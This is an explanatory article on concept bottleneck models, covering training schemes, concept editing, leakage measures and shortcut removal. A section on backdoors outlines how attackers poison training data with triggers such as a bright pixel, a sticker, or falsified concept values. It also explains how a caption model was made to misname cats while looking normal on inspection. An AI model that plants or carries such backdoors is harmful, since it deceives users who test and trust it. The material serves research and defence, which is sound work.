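# Concept bottleneck models as a way to steer what a network learns, and their use in backdoor research

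## What are concept bottleneck models and backdoors?

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that makes predictions in two steps. It first estimates how strongly each of a fixed list of named concepts is present in the input, such as "bone spur" in an x-ray or "black wing" in a photograph of a bird. It then computes its final answer from those estimates alone. The estimates are stored in an internal layer called the concept layer, where each number is labelled with its concept, so people can read the numbers and change any they think are wrong. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a network during training and that appears only under conditions the attacker chose. The concept layer matters to backdoor research because an attacker can also use it to corrupt the network, and because its named values might help a defender notice the corruption.

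### The concept layer

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) is the modern starting point, but the idea is older. In *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) described 50 kinds of animal by 85 attributes and used a layer of attributes to recognise kinds that did not appear in the training images. In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) trained 65 classifiers for traits such as "mustache" or "wearing hat" and passed their outputs to a final classifier, which decided whether two photographs showed the same person. Networks that go straight from pixels to answer soon became more accurate than such systems, and using concepts came to seem like a choice that meant accepting more errors.

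In the notation of Koh and colleagues, a concept bottleneck model has the form ŷ = f(g(x)), where x is the input, such as the pixel values of an image. The concept encoder g turns x into a list of k concept activations, ĉ = g(x), with one number for each concept. The task head f turns this list into the prediction ŷ. The concept layer is called a bottleneck because f receives information about x only through ĉ. An ordinary network is easy to convert. The developer resizes one of its layers to k units and adds a penalty during training whenever a unit disagrees with the label for its concept. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) contrasts this with methods that search the activations of an already trained network for concepts. Those methods may find a concept that merely correlates with what the network computes, whereas a concept bottleneck model has one unit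 per concept by design.

Training a concept bottleneck model requires concept labels. Each training example is a triple (x, c, y) of the input, the true values of its concepts, and the label to predict. Koh and colleagues used two datasets of this kind. One has 36,369 data points from knee x-rays, with ten clinical features that radiologists graded, such as joint space narrowing, bone spurs and calcification, and a label for the severity of arthritis from 0 to 3. The other has 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The bird attributes were noisy, so the researchers replaced each value with the majority vote for the species. If more than half the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having black wings, even if the crow in a particular photograph doesn't.

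The model needs concept labels only during training, because g estimates the concepts afterwards. But few datasets come with such labels, and Lee and colleagues describe several attempts to do without them. These take a list of candidate concepts from a dictionary, a knowledge base or a language model, and score each image against each concept with CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space where their closeness can be measured. Labels that are easier to obtain are one reason the field has grown. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 works, of which two date from 2020 and 50 from 2025.

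The design relies on a strong assumption, stated formally by Knab and colleagues, that the label y is independent of the input x given the concepts c. This means the list of concepts must cover everything in the image that bears on the answer. If the list omits something relevant, the model either loses that information and makes more mistakes, or carries it in activations named after other concepts. The second outcome is called leakage, and it undermines the purpose of naming the concepts.

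### Three ways to train one

Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes. The task loss, T, measures how far a predicted label is from the true one. The concept loss, C, measures the same for concepts, summed over all k of them. Training minimises these losses over all the training examples. The table shows the loss used in each scheme and its error on new data, alongside a standard network with the same layers but no concept supervision. The error is the root mean squared error of the severity score for knees and the share of photographs assigned to the wrong species for birds.

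| Scheme | What training minimises | Error, knees | Error, birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | C(g(x), c) for g; separately, T(f(c), y) for f | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | C(g(x), c) for g; then, with g fixed, T(f(g(x)), y) for f | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | T(f(g(x)), y) + λ·C(g(x), c), for f and g together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard | T(f(g(x)), y), for f and g together | 0.441 | 17.5% |

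The schemes differ in what each half of the network learns from. In independent training, the task head learns from the true concept values, but in use it receives the encoder's imperfect estimates, which it was not trained on. Sequential training removes that mismatch by training the head on the estimates, so it can adjust to the encoder's usual mistakes. Joint training also trains the head on the estimates, but it uses errors in the final label to update the encoder as well as the head, so the concept activations drift towards whatever helps predict the label.

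How far they drift depends on λ, the weight on the concept loss. As λ approaches zero, the joint model becomes the standard one, which has a layer of the right size but isn't trained to make its units represent particular concepts. As λ grows very large, the joint model approaches the sequential one.

All three versions of the concept bottleneck model did slightly better than the standard network on the knee task. They did worse on the bird task, although joint training, which lets the encoder alter the concepts, recovered most of the lost accuracy. Koh and colleagues describe their models as competitive with standard ones, which fits the knee results better than the bird results. They also found that the bird models were less easily misled than standard ones when the backgrounds of the photographs changed.

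### Editing a concept after training

Concept bottleneck models allow test-time intervention, which ordinary networks do not. A user can change a concept activation while the trained model runs, and the task head then recomputes its answer.

A small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a model tells cats from dogs with two concepts, "pointed ears" and "leash", and for some photograph the concept activations are (2, 1). The task head is linear: it multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The weights for "cat" are (1.5, 0.2) and those for "dog" are (0.5, 1.0). The two scores, or logits, are

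cat: 1.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.2

dog: 0.5 × 2 + 1.0 × 1 = 2.0

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each and dividing by the total, so the probability of "cat" is e^3.2 / (e^3.2 + e^2.0), or 0.77. Suppose a user looks at the photograph, decides that the ears are not pointed, and sets the first activation to 0. The logits fall to 0.2 and 1.0, and the probability of "cat" drops to 0.31, so the prediction changes to "dog". This change is predictable from the weights, because "pointed ears" contributed 3.0 to the cat score and only 1.0 to the dog score.

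The edit doesn't change the weights, so the next photograph with the same activations will again be classified as a cat. A training-time intervention changes activations or their targets while the network is learning. This alters the weights, so the effect carries over to later inputs.

Koh and colleagues stress that such an edit changes a value inside the model, not the world. In their hypothetical example, a model uses swelling to predict arthritis. Correcting its estimate of the swelling may well improve the prediction, because swelling and arthritis tend to occur together, even if inducing swelling in a patient would not cause arthritis.

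The researchers simulated an expert to test whether interventions help. For each knee x-ray, a program replaced the predicted concepts with the true values from the dataset, one at a time, in an order fixed in advance using separate data. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, a far larger gain than any choice of training scheme had produced.

However, the size of the gain depended on how the model had been trained. The independent model was slightly worse than the other two with no corrections and the best once the program had corrected all ten concepts, as one would expect, since its task head had trained on true values. Giving the true concepts to a joint model with a very small λ made its error slightly worse, because the values of its concept units had drifted from the concepts and its head had learned to rely on the drifted values. Interventions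 also worked less well when the researchers replaced the task head, a small three-layer network, with a single linear layer, although the accuracy before any correction was similar. They could not explain this result, which is awkward because linear heads are the ones people can understand at a glance, as in the cat and dog example.

The sequential and joint models pass raw scores to the task head, but the bird dataset labels each attribute only yes or no, so Koh and colleagues set each corrected score to a typical high or low value from the training data. They also corrected related attributes together, reasoning that a person who looks at a wing reports its colour rather than answering a separate question about each possible colour. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after they corrected several groups of attributes.

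Unlike these simulated experts, real users sometimes misread x-rays or decline to help. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested the models with 705 real users in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* When people had to tell two species of sparrow apart, an unfamiliar task with concepts that anyone can see, they were right 73% of the time alone and 83% of the time with a concept bottleneck model they could edit. When they sorted fraudulent emails from genuine ones, using vaguer concepts such as "time pressure", the model's prediction alone helped about as much as its concepts did. Roughly a third of those who could edit concepts never edited any.

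### Backdoors

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a simple case that most later work on backdoors in image models starts from. A user who lacks the computing power to train a network pays someone else to do it. The user specifies the architecture, receives the trained weights, tests them on images the trainer has never seen, and accepts the network if its accuracy is high enough. A dishonest trainer therefore wants the network to pass this test but misbehave whenever the input contains a feature the trainer chose, called the trigger.

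The user has fixed the architecture, so the trainer cannot add a separate trigger detector, and the ordinary weights must both classify the input and detect the trigger. Gu and colleagues did this by poisoning the training data. They copied some images of handwritten digits and brightened one pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the originals. They then gave the copies a false label and added them to the training set. Most examples were still clean, so the network learned to read digits, but it also learned from the poisoned examples to give a false label when the pixel was bright, because the learning procedure does not distinguish patterns the user wants from patterns an attacker inserted.

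*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definitions, for classifiers, of the two measurements that describe a backdoor attack's outcome. Clean performance is how well the model does its normal task on ordinary inputs. For a classifier h, it is the probability that h(x) equals the correct label y on test data without triggers. Attack success rate is the probability that h(T(x)) equals the attacker's target label, where T adds the trigger to x. Attackers want both to be high. The paper also defines the poisoning rate as the number of poisoned examples divided by the size of the original training set. It separates attacks that falsify labels from "clean-label" attacks, in which every poisoned example keeps a plausible label and so is more likely to pass a human check.

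By these measures, the digit attack worked almost perfectly. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 ways of making a network mistake one digit for another. The error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than a normally trained network's. On images with the bright pixel, the network failed to give the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time.

They then used American traffic signs, with a sticker about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The backdoored networks classified more than 90% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the network without a backdoor. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it on a real stop sign near their office, and one of the backdoored networks misclassified a photograph of it.

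The backdoor partly survived retraining. When Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a backdoored network on clean Swedish signs, the new network scored 74.9% on ordinary signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A network retrained from one without a backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. A user who tested only on ordinary signs would therefore have seen better results from the backdoored network.

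Attack success rates from different studies are hard to compare because the definition varies by task. Even for classifiers, the rate depends on whether the test set includes images that already belong to the target class. If it does, a perfect model with no backdoor scores 10% when there are ten equally common classes. Lai, Yang and colleagues (2024) exclude such images in *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI*.

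Models that write text need yet another definition. Shen, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models*, study models that describe images in words. They measure their two attacks differently, so the same percentage means quite different things for each. The first attack makes the model insert a set phrase, and they count the outputs that contain it. For the second, which makes the model stop naming a certain thing, they count how often the output omits that thing when the clean model had mentioned it.

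### What concept layers have to do with backdoors

A backdoor trigger can be something with no meaning, such as a bright pixel, and the units that respond to it then have no meaning either. Gu and colleagues found groups of units near the end of the image-processing layers in their traffic-sign networks that became active only when the trigger was present. They could find these units because they knew the trigger and could compare images with and without it. Concept layers, in contrast, represent named quantities. Researchers have used these layers to plant backdoors, attacked the layers themselves, and used them to help detect backdoors.

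The tool is the least obvious of these, because the finished model need not contain a concept layer. Shen and colleagues attach a temporary concept layer to a model that writes captions, to shape what it learns rather than to explain its predictions. They suppress the concepts most closely tied to a word such as "cat" during training, then remove the layer. The rest of the network retains the change. When shown a cat, the model tends to write "dog" or the name of another animal, although the data used to plant the backdoor contained no examples labelled "cat". A person who inspects the delivered model sees its usual architecture, including the original output head (the final layer).

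Attacks on the concept layer leave it in place and corrupt the values it passes to the task head. Lai and colleagues do this by altering a fraction of the training triples (x, c, y). They leave the image x unchanged, overwrite a few entries of the concept list c with a fixed pattern, and replace the label y with the class they want. The trigger is a combination of concept values instead of a mark on the image. The poisoned model behaves normally on ordinary concept lists and is meant to predict the attacker's class whenever the list contains the pattern. Inspecting the images would not reveal the attack, and a few wrong attributes do not stand out in a dataset with hundreds of noisy ones. *Guarding the Gate* (2024) proposes ConceptGuard, a defence for concept bottleneck models against this kind of attack.

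If a backdoor changes which named concepts a network activates, a defender might be able to detect it from a record of those concepts, even without knowing the trigger. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) offers some support for this. It reports that the pattern of active concepts inside CLIP shifted during training on poisoned data but stayed stable during training on clean data. CLIP has no concept layer, so the researchers decoded the concepts from its internal activations. However, they were developing a new attack rather than a detector, and they knew which training run was poisoned. A defender usually has a single model of unknown history and no clean version to compare it with.

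## How does training on concepts change what a network learns?

Concept supervision is the mildest way to steer a network through its concept layer, because the developer only adds concept prediction as a second goal in the training loss, without editing activations or falsifying labels. The weights settle at a compromise between predicting the concepts and predicting the final label. This can make the network rely less on accidental features, such as the background of a photograph, but it doesn't ensure that a unit called "wing colour" encodes wing colour and nothing else.

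### The weight on the concepts

In joint training, the concept loss pulls each activation towards the concept's true value, while the task loss pushes it towards whatever value would improve the final prediction. A little algebra shows how λ, the weight on the concept loss, decides where the two forces balance. Suppose the concept loss is the squared error, as in the x-ray models of Koh and colleagues, and suppose the encoder is flexible enough to set each activation separately. Training then stops moving activation ĉⱼ, whose true value is cⱼ, when

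∂T/∂ĉⱼ + 2λ(ĉⱼ − cⱼ) = 0, or equivalently ĉⱼ = cⱼ − (1/2λ) · ∂T/∂ĉⱼ.

The term ∂T/∂ĉⱼ is the slope of the task loss, or how fast the loss changes as the activation rises. The activation therefore misses its true value by the slope divided by 2λ. This gap is half the slope when λ = 1 and fifty times the slope when λ = 0.01. This is why a joint model comes to resemble a sequential one as λ grows and a standard network as λ approaches zero.

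Koh and colleagues picked the λ that gave the best task accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high, which was 1 for knee x-rays and 0.01 for birds. The two values aren't comparable, because the losses have different scales and the bird models sum the concept loss over 112 attributes, while the x-ray models sum it over ten. The x-ray model trained with λ = 0.01, which worked well for birds, made slightly worse predictions when it received the true concepts.

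A very large λ also causes problems. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) trained models on a small artificial dataset with λ at 10, 20 and 50. At each setting, only three of five training runs reached above 90% task accuracy. The concept loss dominated training so much that some models barely learned the task, although in theory a model with a very large λ should behave like a sequential one.

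### Do standard networks learn the concepts anyway?

Koh and colleagues tested whether a standard network already represents concepts such as bone spurs and wing colours. If it does, training on concepts would only label what the network had already learned. For each concept, they trained a linear probe, a simple model that predicts the concept from a weighted sum of a network's activations, on the layers of a standard network. They then compared the probes' errors with those of a concept bottleneck model's own concept layer.

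The probes did worse than the concept layers. On birds, they got about 9% of the attributes wrong, against 3% for the concept layer. On knees, their root mean squared error was 0.68, against 0.53, and the average correlation between predicted and true concepts was 0.72, against 0.84. The standard x-ray network graded arthritis almost as well as the concept bottleneck models, evidently without representing the radiologists' features in a form that a linear probe could recover. This doesn't prove that the features were absent, because a probe can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form.

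The researchers gave every photograph of a bird species the same attributes, so an encoder could predict "black wing" by recognising a crow from its beak. A low concept error on birds therefore shows that the network can predict the right attributes, but not that it used the right body part to predict them.

Concept labels can also reduce the amount of data a network needs. On knees, a sequential model trained on about a quarter of the data did about as well as a standard network trained on all of it. Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation, worked out for linear regression with very many training examples. They compare the excess error (the error beyond what the best possible predictor would make) of an independent concept bottleneck model with that of a standard one, and show that

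ratio of excess errors ≤ ((k/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²),

where k is the number of concepts, d the number of input features, and σ_Y² and σ_C² the variances of the noise in the labels and in the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input features, label noise of 1 and concept noise of 0.1, the bound is 0.11/1.1, so the concept bottleneck model has at most a tenth of the excess error. If the concepts are as noisy as the labels, the bound rises to about a half. Concepts help most when they are few and cleaner than the label. The bird task has 112 of them, and there the standard network beat the sequential and independent models at every size of training set.

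One control experiment separates the effect of the concept labels from that of the narrow layer by training networks to predict the concepts as a side task, without forcing the final prediction to pass through them. These networks misclassified 16.2% of birds, compared with 17.3% for networks of the same kind trained without concepts, and they did slightly better on the knee task too. So concept supervision can improve what a network learns even when the final prediction doesn't depend on the predicted concepts. However, editing a concept in such a network doesn't change its answer.

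### Birds on the wrong background

Better accuracy on familiar data is weak evidence of which features a network relies on, so Koh and colleagues built a dataset called TravelingBirds to test this. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a picture of a place. In the training images, each species was paired with a randomly chosen type of place, so all robins might appear against the sky. They reshuffled the pairings for the test images, so the robins might all appear on grassy plains instead. A network that had learned to recognise robins by the sky would fail to recognise them there.

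The standard network misclassified 63% of the bird images in the test. The three kinds of concept bottleneck model did better but were still unreliable, misclassifying between 48% and 50%. The standard network had been the most accurate of the four on ordinary photographs, but changing the backgrounds made it the least accurate.

The advantage comes from sharing concepts across species. In the training images, each species has its own type of background, so a standard network can identify the species from the background alone. Now suppose 40 of the 200 species have black wings. To predict "black wing" from the background, an encoder would have to memorize an arbitrary list of 40 types of place, whereas a black wing looks much the same in every picture. Gradient descent tends to learn the wing because it is the simpler pattern. The encoders still seem to have learned some of the list, since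 their concept error was about 7% on the reshuffled images, more than twice the error on ordinary photographs.

By this reasoning, the protection should fail when only one species has a given concept. The concept is then equivalent to the species label, so the background predicts both equally well. Including "beach" or "forest" in the list of concepts is worse, because the concept layer then represents the background directly. Koh and colleagues say they would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

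*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) gives an example using Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. It measures accuracy separately for each pairing of bird and background. When the researchers restricted two types of concept bottleneck model to background concepts, accuracy on the groups with mismatched backgrounds fell by 7.5 to 11.7 percentage points. Accuracy on the groups that dominated the training data hardly changed, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

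Later work supports the original result within limits. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) repeated the TravelingBirds test with newer designs, including concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number. Plain concept bottleneck models handled the new backgrounds better than a recent embedding-based design, perhaps because a single number per concept can carry less information about the background. This advantage disappeared when the researchers shortened the list of concepts. *Interpretable but Fragile* (2026) compared how standard and concept-based classifiers responded to geometric and semantic changes to images from two datasets. Concept layers changed which alterations the classifiers were sensitive to, but did not make them uniformly more robust.

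### When "wing colour" also encodes the species

The task head receives each concept activation as a number between 0 and 1, which can carry more information than a yes or no. This makes leakage possible, where an activation carries information beyond its named concept, and it is hard to see when this happens.

Suppose a model must tell apart four equally common birds, and its concept layer has one unit, "black wing". Crows and ravens have black wings, while wrens and sparrows don't. After joint training the unit produces these values:

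| Species | Black wing, true value | Concept activation |
|---|---|---|
| Crow | 1 | 0.95 |
| Raven | 1 | 0.75 |
| Wren | 0 | 0.25 |
| Sparrow | 0 | 0.05 |

The unit is right every time when its activation is rounded at 0.5. But the unrounded activation is enough to identify the species, while the true concept only narrows the choice to two species.

Training favours this arrangement because it lowers the joint loss. An encoder without leakage outputs 1, 1, 0 and 0. Its concept loss is zero, but the task head can only guess between two birds, so the task loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. With the values in the table, the average concept cross-entropy is 0.17, and a task head with large enough weights can bring the task loss close to zero. The total is then about 0.17λ instead of 0.69, so leakage lowers it whenever λ is below about 4. Leakage can also lower the total at higher values of λ. If the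 activations move to 0.99, 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01, the concept loss falls to 0.03, and leakage lowers the total up to a λ of about 23. Heavier concept supervision therefore shrinks the differences that carry the extra information, but doesn't necessarily remove that information.

The harm appears when someone corrects the model. For example, a photograph of a raven might have an activation of 0.75 for black wings, and the model classifies it correctly. A user sees that the wing is definitely black and sets the value to 1. The closest value the task head was trained on is a crow's 0.95, so the prediction changes from "raven" to "crow" even though the user's correction was accurate.

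In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration that a concept unit can carry information beyond its named concept. They trained models on the knee x-rays with only one of the ten concepts at a time, and compared them with an "oracle" that predicted arthritis severity from that concept's true value. No model that used the concept alone should beat the oracle by much. The oracle's error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept, while the joint models' error ranged from 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 that a joint model achieved with all ten concepts. A single unit named after one clinical feature therefore carried most of the network's information about the knee. Sequential and independent models stayed much closer to the oracle, as expected, since their encoders never learn from the final label.

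The same researchers drew saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a unit. The unit for wing pattern responded to the whole bird, and the unit for leg colour did not respond to the leg. Independent and joint models both showed this, so the task loss can't be the cause. A more likely cause is that all birds of a species share the same labels, so any feature that identifies the species is also a good predictor of leg colour. Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge that saliency maps may be a poor way to show what a unit has learned. The one-concept experiment is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on interpreting a picture.

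### Measuring leakage

Concept accuracy misses leakage, as the four birds show, so researchers turned to information theory. The mutual information I(a; b) is the amount by which knowing a reduces uncertainty about b, and the entropy H(b) is the uncertainty about b to begin with. Parisini and colleagues define a concepts-task leakage score for each concept i:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)).

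This score is the share of the uncertainty about the label that the activation removes, minus the share that the true concept removes. With four equally common birds, the label has 2 bits of uncertainty. The true "black wing" concept removes 1 bit and the leaky activation removes 2, so the score is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. A similar score for interconcept leakage measures how much more two activations reveal about each other than the two true concepts do.

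*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) instead proposes I(y; ĉ | c), the information that all the activations together add about the label once all the true concepts are known. In the example it is 1 bit. This measure doesn't count duplicated information, so it doesn't rise if the "black wing" unit leaks beak shape and beak shape is already on the concept list. The score of Parisini and colleagues would still rise, which matters to a user who wants to correct one concept without affecting another.

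Parisini and colleagues show that ordinary accuracy tests can miss leakage. They trained two models on computer-generated images of coloured shapes, with λ at 0.1 and at 0.01. Both predicted the concepts and the labels with an accuracy of 1.000. When the researchers replaced all the activations with the true concepts, the first model lost no accuracy and the second lost 67 percentage points. The leakage scores clearly distinguished the two models. Across eight datasets or variants, the correlation between the concepts-task score and this kind of loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, so the score is useful as a warning but doesn't predict the loss precisely.

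The leakage scores also help to identify causes. Leakage fell as λ rose, then levelled off above zero, at a higher level in models that passed unbounded scores to the task head than in models that passed probabilities. Removing some of the concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and giving a linear task head a problem that a linear formula can't solve increased it in seven of nine. In the second case, the encoder makes up for the head's limits by building the missing combinations of concepts into the activations. This may partly explain why Koh and colleagues found interventions less effective with linear heads. It can't be the full explanation, because they saw the same effect in independent models, whose encoders are trained separately from the head.

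*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs and found the least leakage, close to zero, in energy-based concept bottleneck models, which score how well concepts and labels fit together. The paper attributes the low leakage to the fact that these models predict the label from the image rather than from the concepts. A low leakage score can therefore be misleading without evidence that the final answer depends on the concepts.

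### Adding a real bottleneck

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the loss function. The concept loss requires each unit to contain enough information to recover its concept, but it doesn't penalize the unit for holding other information. A unit could even encode the entire image and still satisfy the loss. In statistical terms, the loss makes each unit sufficient for its concept but does not make it minimal. "Bottleneck" refers to the layer's width, but even a narrow layer can hold a lot of information because its units take real values.

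The minimal concept bottleneck model addresses this problem by adding a third term to the loss, which measures how far each activation is from a value that depends only on the true concept. A yes-or-no concept has one such value for "present" and another for "absent". In the example with four birds, the new term would push the activations for crows and ravens towards the same number, so the difference between 0.95 and 0.75 would increase the loss. A weight γ sets the strength of this term. The encoder also adds random noise to its activations, which obscures small differences that might otherwise still carry information.

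To test the method, the researchers left some properties of each image out of the list of concepts, then measured how much the concept layer revealed about those properties beyond what the true concepts revealed. The table gives this amount as a percentage of the initial uncertainty, along with task accuracy. The MPI3D and Shapes3D datasets show simple objects whose position, colour and other properties vary systematically. The other three datasets contain photographs of everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-10), birds (CUB) and animals (AwA2). "Minimal" is the strictest setting of γ.

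| Dataset | Leaked, standard network | Leaked, ordinary concept bottleneck | Leaked, minimal | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 35.0% | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 45.5% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8% | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

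The first two rows strongly support the argument. An ordinary concept bottleneck model was almost perfect on MPI3D, but most of that accuracy disappeared when each unit could carry information only about its own concept, so the listed concepts were not enough for the task. The ordinary models also kept information that was useless for the task, such as the orientation of an object in Shapes3D. The minimal models removed this information at every setting of γ.

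The remedy had much less effect on photographs. The leaked share on CIFAR-10 hardly changed, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is hard when images vary a lot. Accuracy also fell less. Concept accuracy on birds dropped only from 96.3% to 95.8%, and task accuracy did not drop with a mild γ. Models with mild and middle settings also responded best when users corrected concepts at test time, whereas ordinary models sometimes made more errors after many corrections.

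The researchers argue that a drop in task accuracy is not a problem, because it shows that predictions rely less on unnamed information. This is persuasive if the goal is to know what a prediction is based on, but less persuasive for a doctor who has to choose between this model and the more accurate one.

### Is leakage always harmful?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that a model without leakage has to be inaccurate, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. With only 22 of the 112 bird attributes, an independent model classified 47.6% of birds correctly. A model with 500 unnamed units beside the concept units reached 73.3%, with nearly the same concept accuracy. It also responded better to corrections, because an extra loss term penalised wrong answers given after the true concepts had replaced its estimates.

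On this view, leakage is benign if the activations keep all the information about the label that the concepts lack, and if the model's information about each concept is in the part that a user edits. As evidence that the leaky model used its concepts sensibly, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species in the two task heads. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, about as many as between two models trained independently from different random starts. Without the extra loss term, 2.0 matched.

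The extra information that would otherwise leak into a concept such as "wing colour" is now in unnamed units. A user can trust the named units more, but still can't tell what the other 500 contribute to a given answer.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, object that the extra loss covers only the case in which a user corrects every concept, while real users correct a few. They proved that corrections can do unlimited harm even when one of the two conditions holds exactly and the other almost exactly. They then trained models with unnamed units on 80 different sets of 50 bird attributes and corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. With the extra loss alone, the average task loss rose above its starting level at some point in 91.2% of the sequences. Adding a term that penalises each single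 correction that makes things worse reduced this to 51.4% and left task accuracy at about 78%.

The harm was common but small. The largest rise in loss during correction averaged 0.0054, and the new term cut it to 0.0004. The finding matters more as evidence that full correction is an inadequate test than for the accuracy of these bird models. A model can pass that test and still respond badly to the two or three edits a person would actually make.

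### Removing a concept and retraining

Leakage occurs when a unit encodes more than its name suggests. Even a unit that encodes only its named concept is a problem if the model shouldn't be using that concept. For example, if most waterbirds in the training data appear over water, the model can learn to use "beach" to predict "waterbird", even though the background is a bad reason for the answer. In a concept bottleneck model, a person can find such a feature, called a shortcut, in the list of concepts and delete it by setting its weights in the task head to zero.

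*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) gives two reasons why deleting a concept is often not enough. First, the encoder may be entangled, so that other units carry part of the deleted concept. If a unit for "hooked seabird beak" also responds to sand, the beach still influences the answer after its own unit is deleted. Second, because the task head could use the background during training, it learned only small weights for the bird's features, and deletion leaves those weights unchanged.

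The 2026 experiments with Waterbirds show the second failure. When the researchers deleted the background weights from a Hoeffding concept bottleneck model without retraining, accuracy on landbirds over water rose by 40 percentage points. Accuracy on waterbirds fell by 23 points over land and 53 points over water, because the edited model had lost its main evidence for "waterbird". Retraining with only bird-related concepts raised accuracy on both groups with mismatched backgrounds by 6 to 13 points.

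But ordinary retraining can bring the shortcut back, because the shortcut still helps predict the class in the training data. Enouen and Galhotra therefore change the data as well, with a method called CBDebug. A person marks the unwanted concepts, and CBDebug uses the model's activations for those concepts as labels for how much beach or forest each training image contains. It then weights the images so that background no longer predicts class.

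The weights come from comparing the training data with a shuffled version. Suppose the training set has 100 waterbirds, 90 of them over water, and 100 landbirds, 10 of them over water. If the class labels were shuffled at random, about 50 of the 100 images over water would be labeled "waterbird". A small classifier learns to tell original pairs of background and label from shuffled ones. If η is the probability it assigns to a pair being shuffled, the image's weight is η/(1 − η). This is 50/90, or 0.56, for a waterbird over water and 50/10, or 5, for a waterbird over land. In each class, the 90 common images then have the same total weight as the 10 rare ones, so the background no longer predicts the class.

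A few images with very large weights can make training unstable, so CBDebug also alters images that received small weights. For example, it might blend a picture of bamboo into a photograph of a waterbird over water while keeping the label "waterbird". It then retrains the model on the altered and reweighted data.

Six people used the method on post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which use CLIP to score images against written concepts, and on PIP-Net, which finds its own concepts as recurring image patches. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly in the group where accuracy was lowest. MetaShift is another dataset with a known shortcut.

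| Model and dataset | Original | Concepts deleted | Deleted, then ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc, Waterbirds | 25.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 51.9 |
| Post-hoc, MetaShift | 84.5 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 89.3 |
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9 | 74.4 | 72.5 | 79.4 |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4 | 55.0 | 53.3 | 57.3 |

Deletion made the post-hoc models worse and helped PIP-Net a little. Enouen and Galhotra suspect this is because PIP-Net has 100 to 200 concepts to use and the post-hoc models have only 10 to 30. After ordinary retraining on Waterbirds, the new background concepts "water" and "bamboo" replaced deleted ones among the post-hoc model's most important concepts. After CBDebug, the most important concepts described bodies, beaks and plumage.

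The largest gain, 26 points, is also the least certain, because results for that model had a standard deviation of 16 points between sessions. Reweighting without altered images did slightly better, at 55.6%. The method also depends on the person's judgement, and it can't handle a concept that is a shortcut for one class but good evidence for another. In a separate test on photographs of celebrities, a language model chose the concepts to remove. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

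The two kinds of model also differ in what retraining could change. In the post-hoc models, the researchers froze the encoder and retrained only the linear task head, so the 26-point gain came from using the same concepts differently. They retrained all of PIP-Net, so its concepts could change too. On Waterbirds it gained 7.5 points, and features of birds replaced two concepts that had responded to bamboo.

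## What does editing concepts during training do?

CBDebug changes the examples a model learns from, but the encoder still computes every concept activation. Training-time interventions act directly on the concept layer by replacing activations or their targets. Researchers use them for two purposes, which are easy to confuse because both are called "intervention".

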